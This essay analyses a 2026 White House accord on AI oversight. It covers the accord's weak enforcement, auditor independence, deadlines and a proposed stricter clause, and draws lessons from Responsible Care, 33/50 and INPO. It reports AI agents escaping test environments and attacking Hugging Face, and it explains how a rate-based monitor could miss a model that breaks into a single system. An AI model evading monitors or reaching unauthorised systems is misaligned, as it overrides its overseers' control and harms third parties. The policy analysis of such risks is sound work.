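The internal team, the auditor and the board could together monitor a company closely for years, but they all report within the company. No official, customer or rival has a right to see what they find.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false claim of commitment as deceptive, but it would be enforcing consumer law rather than the accord.

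The comparison with CFIUS is slightly unfair to the accord's drafters. A foreign buyer accepts strict terms because the president can otherwise block the purchase. The companies at the White House weren't waiting for permission, so the government had less to bargain with. It still had some power, since officials had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June.

Martin's other objection is commercial. Even if the leading companies should slow down to work on safety, they will do so only if safety failures cost them more than slowing down would. Safety work takes money, staff and computing power away from making models more capable, which has driven the companies' growth. He cites Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share offering, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position finds any delay expensive. In the incentive condition,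 the accord changes neither the cost of keeping a promise, c, nor the sanction, F. It may raise V a little, since a company that breaks a promise made beside the president will get more attention.

The accord's one clear "will" is the promise to meet, which the companies may have wanted anyway. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei's essay had asked the government to waive that law for safety work. Martin thinks the companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a sign that federal officials would not enforce it against them. If so, the accord might help developers out of a Stag Hunt by letting them discuss what each would do. But a signature on a one-page document is poor protection against a lawsuit, particularly one brought by a state or under a later administration.

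### One clause redrafted

The following hypothetical version of the auditing clause covers only the danger that prompted the accord and would come much closer to passing the CFIUS test.

> By 31 March 2027, and every six months after that, the Company will have an external auditor test whether its controls stop models from reaching computer systems that the Company has not authorised, including during training and testing. CAISI will choose the auditor and approve the scope of the test. The Company will give the auditor access to all the models, logs and staff it requests. The auditor will send its full report to CAISI and the board committee on the same day, and publish a summary within 30 days. If the auditor finds that a control has failed, the Company will suspend the affected work until the auditor confirms the repair. The Company will pay $5 million for each week in which it breaches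 this clause.

The suspension makes the clause effective, because a company can't just note a failed control and carry on. The auditor can verify whether a model in a closed test environment can reach the internet, which is much more definite than whether controls are robust. Reports to CAISI let officials monitor the company over time, and the weekly payment gives them a way to enforce the clause.

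The payment for a breach has to be large enough to make suspending the work the cheaper choice. If suspension costs the company $4 million a week, a payment of $5 million is enough when officials are certain to detect a breach. If they have only an even chance of detecting it, the payment has to exceed $8 million.

Under a redraft like this, auditors might also stop valuable work over a minor fault, or take so long to confirm a repair that the company falls behind less careful rivals. The greater difficulty is getting companies to sign it. CAISI can't collect payments without a contract or a statute, and a company would want something in return for signing, such as government business or clear permission to coordinate with its rivals on safety.

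### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump said he aimed to keep America ahead in the technology, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), so safety is only part of the force's work.

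The accord's four layers do not require a company to tell outsiders when a model escapes. The mandatory incident reports that the Force is considering would fill this large gap. But if California is right that OpenAI learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face, a duty to report wouldn't have helped much in the first days.

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of all six signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) both quote the White House statement that followed.

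| Deadline | What the companies will do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for internal technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

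The dates are an improvement. From 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. In September the companies could have put off answering indefinitely.

The deadlines are still easier to meet than they first appear. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December, but they have no date for the first audit. They will also announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by the same day, as Sputnik quotes the statement, but each company can decide how long its plan will take. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can delay it until March without breaking the commitment.

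The order of the steps is also odd, because the signatories will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal safeguards. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait for the standards or accept whatever scope the company proposes.

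Suppose a company announces on 31 December that it has formed an internal team, engaged a well-known accounting firm and drawn up a two-page plan for technical controls. On 31 January it adopts a standard requiring it to "review model behaviour regularly". That would be formal compliance, because the company has done everything in the table except hold the board review and can truthfully say it still aims to hold one. A company that had changed its practice could name the tests its auditor will run, the date of the first report and the results that would make it stop a training run.

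### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The third layer attracted the most interest from lawyers. The National Law Review observes that banks, manufacturers and health companies already rely on independent audits, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Audits may suit AI especially well, because rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. But the accord neither names an auditor nor sets audit standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

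Avani Desai makes the fullest criticism in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for Fortune. She welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how an assessor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An assessor might agree to examine only a few controls, or might have helped to design the controls it examines. Customers could mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

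The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. This is a reason for caution about her remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Both would probably bring her firm business and keep out some competitors, perhaps including small research groups that know more about how models misbehave. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither can assess everything. Her description of the gaps doesn't need the same caution, because anyone can check it against the text.

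| | What the accord allows | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The developer picks any firm, even one that helped design its controls | A public body assigns a firm that has done no recent work for the developer |
| Paying | The developer pays and can end the contract | Developers pay into a shared fund, which hires each auditor for a fixed term |
| Setting the scope | The developer decides what the auditor examines | The auditor works through a common list and can add to it |
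| Publishing | The report goes to a committee of the developer's board | The auditor sends its findings to an agency and publishes a summary |

Even an honest auditor can have a financial reason to soften a report on a developer that pays it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract immediately by 40 percentage points, it would cost the auditor $20 million in expectation. A softened report might cost the auditor $100 million in lost reputation if exposed, but if the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is only $10 million. A fixed term that the developer couldn't end would remove that incentive.

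Financial auditing has faced a similar problem with auditors' independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling their clients many other services, set up a body to inspect the auditors, and made independent board committees responsible for hiring them. The accord borrows the board committee but leaves open whether the committee or management hires the auditor. A committee's independence can also be limited. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of the votes at its shareholder meetings, so he can replace directors who displease him.

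A less obvious problem with the scope is that the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer might design a monitor to raise an alarm when a model contacts more than 100 outside systems in an hour. If a model contacted only one system and broke into it, the monitor would not raise an alarm, and an auditor who checks only whether it works as designed would have to pass it. To find this fault, the auditor needs permission to assess whether the control is adequate as well as whether it functions.

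Publication is perhaps the easiest of the four to fix. Companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, but an auditor could, without helping an attacker, disclose what it examined, what it left out and whether it found serious faults. If the full report also went to a federal agency, officials could read the confidential parts and would notice if a developer replaced its auditor after a bad report.

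### A common floor or a substitute for law

The signatories defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). On this view, six rivals have accepted a common minimum, and each can go further. Congress could later make that minimum law, a possibility the accord mentions, and would then be regulating practices that companies had already tried.

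Critics reply that the minimum is very low. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that companies could "define what counts as safety", MercoPress reports. She called the accord "deeply unimpressive". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler similarly argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of oversight.

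They also say that the accord mostly describes what developers do already. This is largely true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy already provided for an outside review about once a year, OpenAI already had a board committee that could reverse release decisions, and both had promised earlier in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It is less true of the others. xAI's framework did not define who decides on a release, and Nvidia's had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An outside auditor who reports to the board could change more at these companies than at Anthropic, so the case for a common floor is strongest for companies like them.

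The accord is not yet a common standard for the industry, however, because it leaves out two of the largest American developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and they may have had harmless reasons for not signing this one.

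The more serious criticism is that the accord will forestall regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Common Dreams notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress have introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. Segerson and Miceli's model shows why a company might sign just to make regulation less likely. Suppose a law would cost the company $80 million a year and the accord costs $5 million. If signing reduces the chance of the law by seven percentage points, the company saves an expected $5.6 million, more than the accord costs, even if the accord does nothing for safety.

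This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well than some other signatories because both had publicly asked for binding rules, though a developer may also want one federal law in place of many state laws. The accord also has not stopped officials from acting. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day, California sued OpenAI in November, and the Force is considering mandatory reports. So far the charge is more plausible for Congress, where legislators who oppose a bill can now cite the accord and suggest waiting to see whether it works.

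The accord would be a more convincing step towards law if missing a deadline had consequences. The text says only that it "may make sense" to codify the four layers, and sets no date or condition for doing so. Under the policy that Segerson and Wu analysed, farmers knew in advance that missing the goal would bring a tax. The equivalent here would be a bill, already drafted, that took effect if any signatory had no completed audit by a fixed date.

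Timing makes it harder to learn from the accord before deciding on legislation. The Force's 120-day review ends around 1 February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline, so the Force must write most of its recommendations before the new auditors have reported much. It could learn something sooner by asking each company for its auditor contract, which should show the fee, the scope, who can end the contract and whether the auditor may publish its findings.

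## Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

An auditor's contract can show what a developer paid for, but not whether its models became safer. Researchers have mostly studied AI commitments by scoring documents, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The chemical industry offers better evidence because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Economists can therefore compare emissions from companies that joined a voluntary programme with emissions from companies that did not.

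### Who joins a voluntary programme

The main difficulty is self-selection, since companies choose whether to join a programme. Suppose signatories cut their emissions by 30% and other companies cut theirs by 10%. The programme may have caused the difference, or companies that were already planning to replace old equipment may have signed because the promise required nothing more of them. Self-selection can also make an effective programme look ineffective, if the most polluting companies join to improve their image and then find pollution hard to cut.

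### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted its Responsible Care code in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt the code, which contained over 100 management practices.

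The code specified what companies had to organise but set no numerical targets. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code.

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Members tended to pollute more than similar firms when the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. Because the industry's weighted emissions fell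 by nearly half over the period, a member could have advertised large cuts since joining even though the code had not caused them.

King and Lenox also measured each firm's emissions relative to those of similar plants. Members improved more slowly on this measure too, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each firm with itself over time. That method controls for permanent differences between firms, including many of their reasons for joining. But it estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that the code slowed it down.

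In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection by looking for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana joins too. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme helps separate the effect of membership from the motives for joining.

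An earlier version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. A simple comparison linked membership to about 20% more pollution per employee. After correcting for which companies joined, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero, so most of the original gap seems to have come from that selection. The most favourable end of the estimated range was a cut of only 2%. In the final version, with 3,278 plants, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants. The method assumes that learning to cut pollution at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for a company to do so at its others, which may not always be true.

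The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

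One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its own staff, so a manager who hears about a safer procedure at an association meeting has good reason to adopt it, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, a voluntary code may do more to stop thieves from stealing a developer's model weights than to stop customers from using the model to harm strangers.

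### What outside certification changed

The association overhauled the programme in 2002. In its reply to Lenox's findings, quoted in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system". It also made outside certification of that system mandatory from 2005. Accredited auditors would visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company would have to renew its certificate every three years.

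This made it possible to test whether outside checks would make the programme more effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, which removes trends shared by both groups. Because companies chose whether to join, they also used factors that influenced that choice but should not directly affect the plant's emissions. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

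A preliminary 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado shows how easily a study could have reached the opposite conclusion. Average emissions at members' plants fell from about 190,000 pounds a year to 120,000 after certification, while those at other plants fell from 98,000 to 80,000. But a few very large plants dominate such averages. When the economists compared proportional changes instead, emissions had fallen at about the same rate in both groups.

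Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification did not measurably reduce accidents either.

The most likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but no standard limited its emissions. There may also have been less left to achieve, since by 2002 the law covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. There is more encouraging evidence from ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management on which the association modelled its certification. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut pollution more than others did. However, companies choose ISO 14001 for themselves, whereas the association imposed certification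 on every member.

Auditors under the White House accord will likewise check controls that each developer designs for itself. The chemical results suggest that developers could pass such audits for years without their models becoming any less likely to escape from tests.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted to cut the national total by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. By July 1991, more than 200 companies had made commitments (EPA 1991), and about 1,300 eventually took part. According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, each company set its own goal, and some promised to eliminate the chemicals entirely. Companies faced no penalty from EPA for missing their goals.

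By 1994, releases and transfers had fallen by 50.7%, or 757 million pounds, a year ahead of schedule, according to an EPA text reposted by MapCruzin. But *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditing office, GAO, found that 40% of the reductions up to that point had happened before the programme existed, and that companies that never joined accounted for 26%. These two shares may overlap, so participants made between 34% and 60% of those reductions after the programme began, and some of these would have happened anyway.

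Other laws explain part of the remainder. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the Clean Air Act already required companies to phase them out, so Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded both from her evaluation. Pollution was also falling more widely. EPA (1997) reported that releases of toxic chemicals had declined by 46% since 1988.

Reported amounts of the programme's 17 chemicals fell nearly twice as fast after 1991 as those of other chemicals. Between 1992 and 1993, participants cut theirs by 20% and non-participants by 0.6%. The programme may have caused this gap, but self-selection would also produce it if companies that already planned cuts were the most willing to sign.

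Studies that try to correct for this reach different conclusions. The 2013 draft lists Khanna and Damon (1999), Innes and Sam (2008) and Bi and Khanna (2012) among those that found voluntary programmes effective, and Gamper-Rabindran (2006) among those that found 33/50 ineffective. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also concluded that 33/50 had not reduced emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Their earlier study had found a general downward trend in emissions, which makes the programme look more successful than it was if ignored.

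Even so, 33/50 was better designed than Responsible Care in one respect, because it set a numerical target and the law required companies to report their progress towards it whether or not they had joined. Economists therefore argue about why emissions fell, but they can't yet establish whether most AI risks have fallen.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

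About every two years, INPO sends a team to inspect each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and can recognize problems such as a neglected pump or a careless handover from experience at their own plants. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are not public, but INPO's president has shown them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating.

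The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost a utility money even without a public scandal. In the incentive condition, this cost adds to the sanction, F, and doesn't depend on goodwill, V.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

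The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. Pressure from peers had more effect once the plant was closed and its owner was losing money every day. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards.

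Rees considers INPO highly successful, and emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But INPO's contribution to this improvement can't be isolated, because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time, which left no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and each avoided shutdown saved a utility money.

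Shutdowns are also only a rough guide to the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant regularly. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily check how often INPO has missed such dangers in its ratings.

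### When AI resembles each case

Summarising his research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. They also need clear, impartial evaluation and a way to revise their rules. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

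| Condition | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Emissions and accidents, but the code set no target | Pounds of 17 chemicals | Shutdowns and other warning signs | Some, such as escapes from tests, but developers do most of the counting |
| Number of companies | About 160 members among 1,500 firms | About 1,300 | Every nuclear utility | A handful of leaders, with others close behind |
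| Shared loss of reputation | Strong | Weak | Very strong | Partial |
| Regulator able to act | Not on breaches of the code | Not on missed goals | Yes | Yes in the EU, less clearly in the United States |

The small number of leading AI developers makes INPO an attractive model, but utilities had less reason to keep secrets from one another. Most had a local monopoly and charged prices set by regulators, so they could share expertise without losing customers to one another. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn things of great commercial value to OpenAI. AI developers could more easily share information about accidents than inspect one another, or they could hire independent inspectors.

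Whether AI developers share a reputation is harder to judge. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission investigated several developers, so one company's failure did affect others. But customers who lose confidence in OpenAI can switch to Google, whereas a public that turned against nuclear power would have turned against every utility that used it. A shared reputation can also encourage the wrong response because, as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without improving its conduct.

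Some writers on AI governance find the nuclear comparison useful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers should be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and have to insure against them, as nuclear operators do. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press for stricter rules, but doesn't regard insurance as a substitute for regulation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine regimes and concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI audits. A jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff for this, the paper concludes, but the EU's AI Office has far fewer.

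Others doubt that anyone can inspect a model as engineers inspect a reactor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model's safety depends heavily on how and where people use it. A request for a marketing email, for instance, doesn't reveal whether the sender plans to use it for fraud. On this view, a developer's good rating would be weak evidence of how much harm its models do.

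This objection is strong for misuse but weaker for escapes like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, because a test environment is a particular place with controls that an inspector can try to defeat. INPO-style peer inspection would suit that problem best, if a regulator could suspend the tests. For misuse, officials could follow 33/50 and set a numerical target, such as halving the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards, and have an outside body measure the results. A commitment only to appoint teams, auditors and committees is closest to Responsible Care, whatever the technology.

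The accord offers a chance to collect better evidence. Officials could ask the six signatories and two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, how often their models reached systems they were not supposed to reach, before and after September 2026. Eight companies are too few for a study like those of the chemical industry, and the two non-signatories may differ from the signatories in other ways.
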